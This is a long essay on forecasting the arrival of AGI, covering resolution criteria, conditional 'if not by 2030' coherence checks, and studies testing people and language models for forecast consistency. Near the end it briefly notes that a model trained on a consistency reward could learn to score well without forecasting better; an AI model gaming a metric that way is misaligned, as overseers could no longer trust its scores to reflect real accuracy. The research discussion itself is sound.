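These measure different things, so better data on any one of them won't make the verdicts agree. Some of the verdicts also became outdated quickly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version of ARC-AGI under the standard setup, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

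Forecasts also differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labor. Someone who had expected full automation in 2116 learns almost nothing from its absence in 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people who share a definition and data still reach very different dates.

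### How forecasting sites decide

A forecasting site needs written resolution criteria, which define when a question counts as settled. An early Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has four conditions: a conversation test, pronoun puzzles that call for common sense, a good score on the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said that models had reportedly met every condition except the game.

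But Mollick credited three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), while the question requires a single system. The question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can hardly check. In the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of the game and the single-system rule. That market also required "industry experts" to agree, and a commenter refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

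According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Metaculus's harder question includes a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the question's definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it requires robotic skills, and a system could do most remote jobs without them. It is too loose because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do those jobs. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only seven traders, implied a 76% chance that its creator wouldn't consider the system that settles the Metaculus question to be AGI.

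Written criteria therefore stop people from moving the bar, but they also preserve any mistake in where its makers first set it.

### Companies that lower the bar

Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary to exclude machines, and that AI companies now try to erase it. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Both companies gain if investors believe these claims, and AGI Society notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

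The label can also have legal consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI. Scientific American reports that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration, though the panel would still need a standard to apply.

An announcement that AGI has arrived is weak evidence when it comes from a company eager to make the claim. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of meeting her own definition of AGI. Suppose also that its maker would call it AGI 90% of the time if it meets her definition and 45% of the time if it doesn't. The announcement then raises her probability from 10% to only 18%. If the second rate were 5% instead of 45%, the announcement would raise her probability to 67%.

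This bias makes the claim that AGI is here less believable, while the AI effect does the same to the claim that it isn't here yet. The two don't cancel out, and together they leave the forecaster with less evidence in both directions.

### Fixing the question in advance

The best protection is to write down the definition, and who will judge whether it has been met, before the evidence comes in. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this by listing ten varied tasks and stating that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus could then answer Huang by pointing to the list.

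If a forecaster later finds a better definition, she should open a second question and keep the first one open. If the new standard is strictly harder, no machine met it in any year when none met the old one. Those years are weaker evidence about the new standard, though, because she had less reason to expect success in them. If the new standard is easier, she has to check whether a machine has already met it.

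Using several thresholds for AGI is better than relying on one. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many imperfect indicators and deciding beforehand which results would force a rethink. Examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

Each threshold can then provide its own evidence. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* covered one contest, with a deadline of the end of 2025, and would resolve to yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano acknowledged success. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the forecast as a hit because a Google model scored 35 points out of 42 in 2025.

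Suppose a forecaster had given AI a 60% chance of winning gold by then if AGI is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. The medal favors "easy" by 6 to 1. Suppose she had also put the chance that no AI would be able to do most remote jobs by the end of 2026 at 60% if AGI is easy and 95% if it is hard. The absence of such an AI favors "hard" by about 1.6 to 1. Together, the two results favor "easy" by nearly 4 to 1. If she had asked only whether AGI had arrived, she would have counted only the absence and moved toward "hard".

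She can multiply the two ratios only if the 60% and 95% already account for the medal. An AI that wins gold in mathematics is more likely to be good at other work too, so its failure to take over remote jobs should surprise her more than it would have before the medal.

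## Using "if not by 2030" questions to check a forecast

Once a forecaster has settled what would count as AGI, anyone can check whether her distribution hangs together without waiting to see when AGI arrives. The coherence check has four steps:

1. Ask for her chance of arrival by each of several dates, including some distant ones, and her chance of "never".
2. Choose a date s and work out what those answers imply if the event hasn't happened by then.
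3. On another day, without showing her the first answers, ask: "If it hasn't happened by s, by what date would you give it even odds?"
4. Compare her date with the implied one.

For step 2, let m be the implied median date. The conditioning rule has to give one half at m:

(F(m) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)) = 1/2, so F(m) = (1 + F(s))/2

If she gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2030, m is the date at which her distribution reaches 70%. If s is her median, m is the date at which it reaches 75%. If she has put so much probability on "never" that her distribution doesn't get as high as the formula requires, the coherent answer is that the event will probably never happen.

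### Scoring the gap

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 60% by 2035, 70% by 2040 and 80% by 2050. These probabilities imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, her median should be the end of 2040. A week later, she is asked directly what her median would be in that case, and she says 2033.

Her answer is seven years too early, but years are a poor measure of the error because, where a distribution has a long, flat tail, a change of two or three percentage points can move a date by a decade. It is better to calculate the conditional probability of arrival by her date and compare it with 50%. By linear interpolation, her distribution reaches 52% at the end of 2033, so the chance of arrival by then, given none by 2030, is (52 − 40)/60, or 20%, rather than the 50% she gave it.

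Some of a gap may come from rounding. If she rounds to the nearest five points, each probability could be off by r = 2.5 points. With d as the date she named, the conditional chance then lies between

1 − (S(d) + r)/(S(s) − r) and 1 − (S(d) − r)/(S(s) + r)

Her answer fails only if 50% is outside this range, and its distance from the nearer end is a reasonable score.

| Her answer | Chance by then, given none by 2030 | Range allowing for rounding | Score |
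|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 20% | 12% to 27% | 23 points |
| 2040 | 50% | 43% to 56% | 0 |
| 2045 | 58% | 52% to 64% | 2 points |

People round dates as well. If "2045" could mean 2043, that answer passes too.

A bad score doesn't show which answer is wrong. The forecaster who said 2033 may decide that AGI would follow soon after 2030, in which case she has put too much probability on the years after 2035. Or she may keep her distribution and withdraw her answer of 2033.

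### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes full arrival-time distributions for several levels of AI. In March 2026 Ord split Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by US presidential term. The first column of figures below is Ord's, and the other two are derived from it.

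| When it arrives | As of March 2026 | If not by January 2029 | If not by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | | |
| Next term (2029–2033) | 35% | 49% | |
| The one after (2033–2037) | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the current term ends without such an AI, the implied median is the date at which the distribution reaches 64%. It reaches 63% in January 2033, so the median falls just after the end of the next term, about four years later. If that term also ends without one, the median becomes the date at which the distribution reaches 81.5%. Ord puts the 90% point somewhere after 2050. If we place it at the start of 2051 and spread the probability evenly from 2037, the median is around 2042, more than nine years after that term ends.

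The average yearly chance rises from 11% in the current term to 15% in the next, then falls to 10%. From 2037 to 2050 it is at most about 6%. Todd and Patel expect a similar pattern, with a lower yearly chance once the build-up of computing slows.

Someone who accepts the first column is asked how likely such an AI is to arrive next term if the current term ends without one. The coherent answer is 49%. If she says 35%, she has forgotten to redistribute the 28% that the current term had. If she says 80%, she implies that the next term's chance was 80% × 72%, or 58%, from the start. The forecast gave a 72% chance that no such AI would arrive this term, so an empty term would be no reason to discard it. Thinking that the forecast had failed may be the most tempting mistake, and it would lead her to a very low answer, such as 20%.

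### Tails nobody thought about

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
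| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates differ by five months and the late ones by forty years, so the question "If not by January 2030, then when?" concerns a different part of the distribution for each forecast.

Halstead's answer needs no interpolation, because the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives Halstead's chance as 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If there is no automated coder by 2030, the implied median is January 2035, because 80% is halfway from 60% to 100%. If there is none by 2035, the implied median is January 2050, Halstead's 90% date. The median wait would grow from five years in 2030 to fifteen in 2035. Halstead may well believe this, but few people who say "60% by 2030" have considered whether they expect the wait to grow this way.

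For Lifland, the implied median is the date at which the chance reaches 75%, and the three figures in the table don't determine it. It would be 2047 with a constant hazard between 2030 and 2070, but 2036 with a Pareto tail counted from August 2026. A direct answer to the "if not by 2030" question would therefore add information that the usual three figures don't contain.

The question is most revealing when the forecaster is confident. Kokotajlo's August forecast leaves only a 10% chance that the event won't have happened by April 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. Any later date he gave in answer to the question would be consistent with that statement, so the check can't expose a contradiction. But a forecaster can still use it to spell out what the remaining few percent consist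 of. If she quickly thinks of a war, a missing insight and a funding collapse, she has reason to doubt that 5% is enough for all of them.

These tails can be very long. A reader commenting on Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Long tails also mean a forecaster may become less certain as time passes. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, which publishes these forecasts, whether another year of data would narrow the forecast for an automated coder. The group replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could grow if the date came to look later, because it would be spread over more years.

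### Ord's case for broad timelines

Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, yet the distribution of his that Ord used has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord argues that everyone should have "broad timelines" of roughly this shape, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so a forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of her peers see things more clearly than she does. Many of those peers are also very unsure. Each of the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval, for AI that changes civilization, runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038.

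The disagreement is a good reason to combine several people's distributions, and Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. Conditional questions expose a common mistake in using such a mixture. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and, failing that, 50% by 2035. Another gives 10% by 2030 and, failing that, 10% by 2035. A forecaster who trusts them equally today might average the second figures and give AGI a 30% chance by 2035 if it hasn't arrived by 2030. But, as with Davidson's mixture of rules, the weights have to change too. The first expert's weight falls from 50% to 31%, so the correct chance is 22%.

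Ord also wants forecasters to stop summarizing such distributions with one number, because most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes a related confusion. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the group's 2025 forecast with the median of a later forecast, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

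The breadth of the distribution also matters for plans. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. One reader accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should work on the early scenarios, where they would have more influence. Ord and this reader disagree about what to do, and both can pass the same coherence check.

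A forecaster with a broad distribution won't rule out an early date, but she can still give it far too little weight. In March, Ord gave his threshold less than a 10% chance of being reached before 2028, while Lifland and colleagues now give a somewhat different threshold a 35–65% chance.

### How a forecast should move without news

The same calculation can cover every date up to a deadline. A conditional prediction curve shows how a forecast should change if the forecaster learns only that the event hasn't happened. To draw one, she needs a single probability and an assumption about the shape of the hazard rate.

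Let p(s) be the probability she gives at time s that the event will *not* happen by a deadline τ. If the hazard is constant, her probability at a later time t should be

p(t) = p(s)^((τ − t)/(τ − s))

The exponent is the share of the waiting period that remains. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030, so p(s), the chance that it doesn't, is 0.6. If the event still hasn't happened at the end of 2028, half the period remains, and p(t) is the square root of 0.6, or 77%. Her forecast for the event should have fallen to 23%.

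Other shapes give different curves from the same starting point. The curves below use the Weibull distribution, as Hamilton did for AI agents, with time measured from the end of 2026.

| End of year | Falling hazard (k = 1/2) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2027 | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| 2028 | 14% | 23% | 36% |
| 2029 | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

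A rising hazard suits an event that can happen only after a series of smaller steps, such as a country's stockpile passing some large number. As time passes without the event, the chance that it happens by the deadline barely changes at first, then drops steeply near the end.

These curves help in interpreting old forecasts. If the forecaster still says 40% at the end of 2028 and the hazard is constant, she must either have seen evidence that raised her forecast by 17 percentage points or have forgotten to update. If the hazard is rising, the difference is only 4 points and may be rounding. A forecasting site could also use the curve to lower her forecast automatically between visits, instead of scoring her on a number she no longer believes. The curve doesn't apply when the event can happen only on a fixed date, such as an election result. In that case the passage of time isn't evidence,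 and the forecast should stay the same until there is news.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass all these checks and still be far off. The AI Futures Project's model simulates many possible futures, each with its own arrival dates. Asking what it implies if there is no AGI by 2030 means discarding the futures in which AGI arrives by then and counting the rest, so the conditional answers always agree with the distribution. Yet Lifland and colleagues report that in August even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By November they thought METR's findings implied a factor of about 1.7.

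The check is more useful for finding mistakes than for choosing between forecasters. All three August forecasts for an automated coder can be coherent, although at most one can be close to the best reading of the evidence.

### Supposing, predicting and guessing why

Asking a forecaster to suppose only that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 is different from asking what she will think then, because by then she will know much more. For example, she might think that if AGI hasn't arrived, it's equally likely that progress will have stalled, leaving a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, or that researchers will be very close, leaving a 70% chance. Her conditional forecast now should be 40%, the average of the two, even though she can be sure that her forecast at the end of 2030 won't be 40%.

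A later forecast that differs from an earlier conditional one therefore does not prove that the forecaster is incoherent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months in response to news.

A forecaster's answer to an "if not by 2030" question may also understate how much their forecast would change if 2030 did end without AGI. In three experiments, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012, *Updating*) found that people changed their other judgments less when they supposed something than when they learned it.

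The hardest problem is that she may read a reason into the condition. Asked to suppose that AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, she may picture a government-ordered pause and answer as if one had happened. Some shift in that direction is correct. Say she gives a long pause a 20% chance. Without one, AGI has a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and, failing that, a 40% chance by 2035. With one, it has no chance by 2030 and 5% by 2035. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that there was a pause rises from 20% to 33%, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 28%. If she takes the pause for granted she will say 5%, and if she ignores it she will say 40%. (The pause itself would still say little about how hard AGI is.)

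The distribution itself can have the same ambiguity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August that they hadn't made clear whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If the forecaster in the example did that, her distribution would imply 40% by 2035. If someone then asked her the question without that condition and she correctly said 28%, she would seem to have contradicted herself.

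The wording of the question matters too. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, distinguishes two ways of supposing that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*. If he *didn't* write it, someone else did, but if he *hadn't* written it, probably nobody would have. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, call these indicative and subjunctive supposition. The coherence check needs the indicative, which treats the condition as something the forecaster might find out. A subjunctive wording, such as "If AGI *were* somehow not to arrive by 2030", can lead her to imagine whatever would have stopped it.

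Separate questions, worded along these lines, keep the different meanings apart:

| Purpose | Wording |
|---|---|
| Coherence check | "Suppose you learn that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, and learn nothing about why. What is the chance that it arrives by the end of 2035?" |
| Reason for the delay | "On the same supposition, what is the chance that a pause, a war or a funding collapse had stopped most work for a year or more?" |
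| Forecast without a slowdown | "Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 and nobody has deliberately slowed the work. What is the chance that it arrives by the end of 2035?" |
| Prediction of a future view | "If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, what range of probabilities might you then give for 2035?" |

The second question is worth asking even of a forecaster who passes the first, because two people who both say 28% may have very different reasons, and a pause that ends in 2031 should then change their forecasts by different amounts. The answer to the third question should be compared only with a distribution that also assumes no deliberate slowdown.

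## How well people and AI models pass such checks

People guess fairly well how much longer familiar things will last, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether they or AI models give coherent answers about an event that keeps not happening. The closest evidence comes from experiments on everyday predictions and consistency tests on language models.

### Guessing a total from the time elapsed

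Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long a man will live if he is now 18, or how long a caller will be on hold in total if he has already waited 3 minutes. Each student answered for five of the nine kinds of quantity studied, and saw only one of five starting values for each.

For seven of the nine kinds, Griffiths and Tenenbaum used real data as the prior, such as the takings of 5,302 films and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. They assumed, as Gott did, that the student comes across the thing at a random point in its life. The best guess was the median of the resulting distribution, and the formula for that guess depends on the shape of the prior.

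| Quantity | Best guess for the total | Students' median guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Close to the average at first, later a little above the current value | Matched |
| Film takings, poem lengths | A fixed multiple of the current value (about 1.5 for films) | Matched |
| Terms in the US House | Current value plus a constant | Matched |
| Pharaohs' reigns | Current value plus about 6.5 years | Too high |
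| Baking times for cakes | No simple rule | Close |
| Time on hold | Unknown, as experts disagree about the prior | About 1.3 times the current value |
| Marriages | Not calculated | 52% answered "forever" |

As a group, the students got the direction of the update right. Their guesses implied that a man's remaining years shrink as he ages, that a politician's remaining term stays the same however long they have served, and that a film's future earnings grow with what it has already earned. They clearly weren't using Gott's formula, which would predict a total of twice the current value in every case.

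When predicting the length of a pharaoh's reign, the students correctly added a constant to the years already reigned, but the constant was too large. Another 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, and a prior based on that figure adds about 12 years instead of the correct 6.5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people reason from modern monarchs and don't adjust enough for the shorter lives in ancient Egypt. A forecaster who borrows a reference class for AGI can make the same mistake, choosing a sensible shape for the prior but a badly wrong timescale.

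These results don't show that any one student had a coherent distribution in mind. Each point on the curve is the median of a few dozen people who answered once, and those medians can fall on the right curve even if each person remembers only a few examples. Other researchers had used everyday predictions like these to help argue that the mind is near-optimal at probabilistic inference, a broader claim that Marcus and Davis (2013) question.

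The question about marriage is the most like an AGI forecast, because divorce, like AGI, may never happen. "Forever" was a reasonable answer, since about half of marriages don't end in divorce, but it made medians useless, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the question. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people handle a probability of "never", which Falk and colleagues' students got wrong in the late-night bus problem.

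Language models seem to have learned priors similar to people's. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 repeatedly predicted a total, and each prediction helped set the next question, until its answers settled on its prior. For six everyday quantities, including life spans and pharaohs' reigns, the most common values matched those from people, though this was judged only by eye.

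### Published forecasts for AGI

No forecaster seems to have published both a probability distribution for AGI's arrival and a separate estimate of when it would arrive if it hasn't by some date. So we don't know how far any named forecaster's estimate would differ from the one their distribution implies. Kokotajlo and Halstead have published distributions that imply such estimates, but not the estimates themselves. Patel said in 2025 that the yearly chance of AGI would fall after 2030, but didn't give a number. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, which makes his view of the years after that more interesting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a conditional question about dates, but the condition was that AGI does arrive before 2100.

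The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) did publish a conditional forecast for AGI, though on a different condition. It thought AGI was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockades nor invades Taiwan. If the 20% is relative and the overall chance of AGI is p, the chance of AGI without a conflict is 1.2p. Since p must be at least 1.2p times the chance of no conflict, the chance of no conflict is at most 1/1.2, or about 83%. The forecast is therefore coherent only if the group gave a conflict at least about a 17% chance. If the group gave it a 25% chance, the forecast would imply that a conflict cuts the chance of AGI to 0.4p.

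Some of the group's forecasts also gave only an 80–90% chance that AGI ever arrives, because a catastrophe might come first. The probability of that outcome needn't grow with each year without AGI, unlike the probability that AGI is impossible, because a forecaster still at work in 2040 will know that no such catastrophe has happened.

### The first tests on language models

Consistency checks are easier to run on language models than on people, because a model can answer each question in a fresh session with no memory of its other answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

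In one check, the models predicted quantities such as the men's 100-metre record for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A record can't get slower, so predictions that move the wrong way must contain an error. The score for this check is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the predictions and the years, with its sign chosen so that ρ is 1 when all the predictions are in the right order. In another check, the models gave the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of each given the other. These four probabilities have to satisfy Bayes' rule, so the score is the square root of the absolute difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A).

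Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 53% | 11% |
| The same question reworded | 31% | 13% |
| Predictions over successive years | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except the one on conditional probabilities. Instructing it to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong violations on such pairs to 3%, but strong violations on reworded questions rose to 17%.

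Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks. The most useful one for arrival times is called COND:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

If A is "no AGI by the end of 2030" and B is "AGI by the end of 2035", this is the conditioning rule. A longer version, CONDCOND, chains two conditions and could cover "none by 2030, none by 2035, then arrival by 2040". Another check, EXPEVIDENCE, tests whether a forecast equals the average of the model's forecasts with and without some other event, weighted by the probability of each case.

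Paleka and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A set of answers fails if that profit is at least 0.01, about what a trader could make from someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

The forecaster who answered 2033 when her own distribution implied 2040 scores about 0.05 on COND, five times the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, averaged 0.04 and failed 41% of the COND checks on questions from forecasting sites. It averaged 0.07 and failed 66% on questions drawn from news articles.

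### Newer models

Newer models still show these failures, at least when each question is asked in a separate session. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error).

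In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the chances of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a given range. They scored each model by the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. To make the probabilities coherent, at least one must change by at least this amount, and none needs to change by more. The average score was 0.2 percentage points for the best model and 20 for the worst.

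Questions about several days at once were harder. GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, was less coherent when the questions tied two days closely together, with the number of questions held fixed. Irrelevant remarks reduced its coherence more. Telling the model about a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% increased its incoherence about tenfold.

They also ran a test similar to one of non-arrival, asking about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, on the condition that the company was still listed. The error was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, between three and four times the error for the next day. But this test checks only whether the conditional probabilities agree with one another. It doesn't measure how likely the company is to survive, so a model that had failed to rescale its probabilities after assuming the company survived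 could still pass.

Arrival forecasts also have to stay coherent as time passes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 models often did worse when they received all the news since a question opened than when they received only the latest item. The models treated small fluctuations as evidence and changed their forecasts even where human forecasters had kept theirs steady. They may therefore do poorly on long waits, which produce a lot of news that should barely change the forecast.

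*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a related test of whether a model's belief shifts systematically as it reads more of its own answers. Those answers contain no new outside information, so a predictable shift is an error. A falling chance of arrival by a fixed deadline isn't an error of this kind, because each year without the event provides evidence.

### Does consistency track accuracy?

A forecast for 2050 can't be graded for 24 years, and by then the model that made it will be long out of use. Consistency checks give a result the same day. To avoid such a wait, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that won't resolve until 2028. The checks are even more useful if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate.

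So far, forecasters that do better on some of these checks have also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across their forecasters, the correlation between COND violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. Other checks were much less closely related to accuracy. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models.

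A conditional check did best, which is encouraging because the "if not by 2030" question is the same kind of check. But both samples are small. A more capable model is also likely to be better at both arithmetic and forecasting, so the correlation doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. This improved results on the checks they had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve results on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. For the forecaster with the 2033 answer, the same method would raise her chance of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 46% and lower her conditional chance from 50% to 36%. It spreads the correction over all her answers because the inconsistency doesn't show which one was wrong.

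Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. Violations fell by 82–90%. The Brier score fell by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. Training for accuracy also helps consistency a little. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that it cut the guaranteed profit by 15% overall, although answers about events and their opposites became less consistent.

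AI forecasters have almost caught up with the best people. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using different questions, although its human forecasts dated from 2024.

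de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". That seems at odds with the failures above, but the way researchers ask explains much of the difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model can make its answers agree when it sees them together, but it doesn't work out the related answers when it sees only one question. Someone who wants a coherent arrival forecast from a model should therefore ask for all the dates at once, while someone who wants to test the model should ask for them separately.

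Nearly matching professionals on questions that resolve within months is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass many of these checks without using any information about the events. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the checks on opposites, on rewording and on EXPEVIDENCE. It would fail COND, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a model that takes all its answers from a single probability distribution passes COND as well, however inaccurate that distribution is. In 1957, for example, the time-invariant rule would have given coherent forecasts for fusion power that were far too optimistic.

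Training could push a model toward forecasts that are consistent but inaccurate. If the reward depends only on consistency, the model gains as much by changing a correct answer to fit a wrong one as by doing the reverse, and the easiest way to make all its answers fit is to use a simple formula. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. Yuan and colleagues saw a mild case of this in a language model without their training, which produced perfectly consistent forecasts with a Brier score 4% worse than that of the inconsistent originals. Consistency is therefore a reasonable part of a training target only if the target also includes questions whose outcomes are known.

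### The missing test

A direct test would ask each forecaster for three probabilities: that an event happens by an early date, that it happens by a later date, and that it happens by the later date if it hasn't happened by the early one. Models would answer each question in a separate session. People would answer the questions at least a week apart, and half of them would get the conditional question first.

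A forecaster's answers would show whether she forgot to rescale her probabilities, as in the example with presidential terms, or ignored the condition and repeated her unconditional figure. A single answer could be a slip, so the test needs many events. If the gaps between her answers and the coherent ones have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 125 events would usually be enough to detect an average error of 5 points.

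Most of the events should have early dates only a few months away. Once an early date passes without the event, the conditional forecast becomes an ordinary one. Researchers can soon grade it and see whether forecasters who are more coherent about non-arrival are also more accurate. They could also ask for a new forecast on that day and compare it with the conditional one, which people made when they were only supposing that nothing would happen by then.

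Another version would adapt Griffiths and Tenenbaum's design. Each person, or each separate session of a model, would read that the same invented research field had failed to reach its goal for 10, 20, 40 or 80 years, and guess how much longer it would take. They would be reasoning as Gott did if the typical guess doubled each time the elapsed wait doubled, and assuming a constant hazard whose rate they already knew if it stayed the same. The description should allow "never" as an answer, and the researchers should record how often participants choose it at each length of wait, instead of dropping the question, as happened with the one about marriages.
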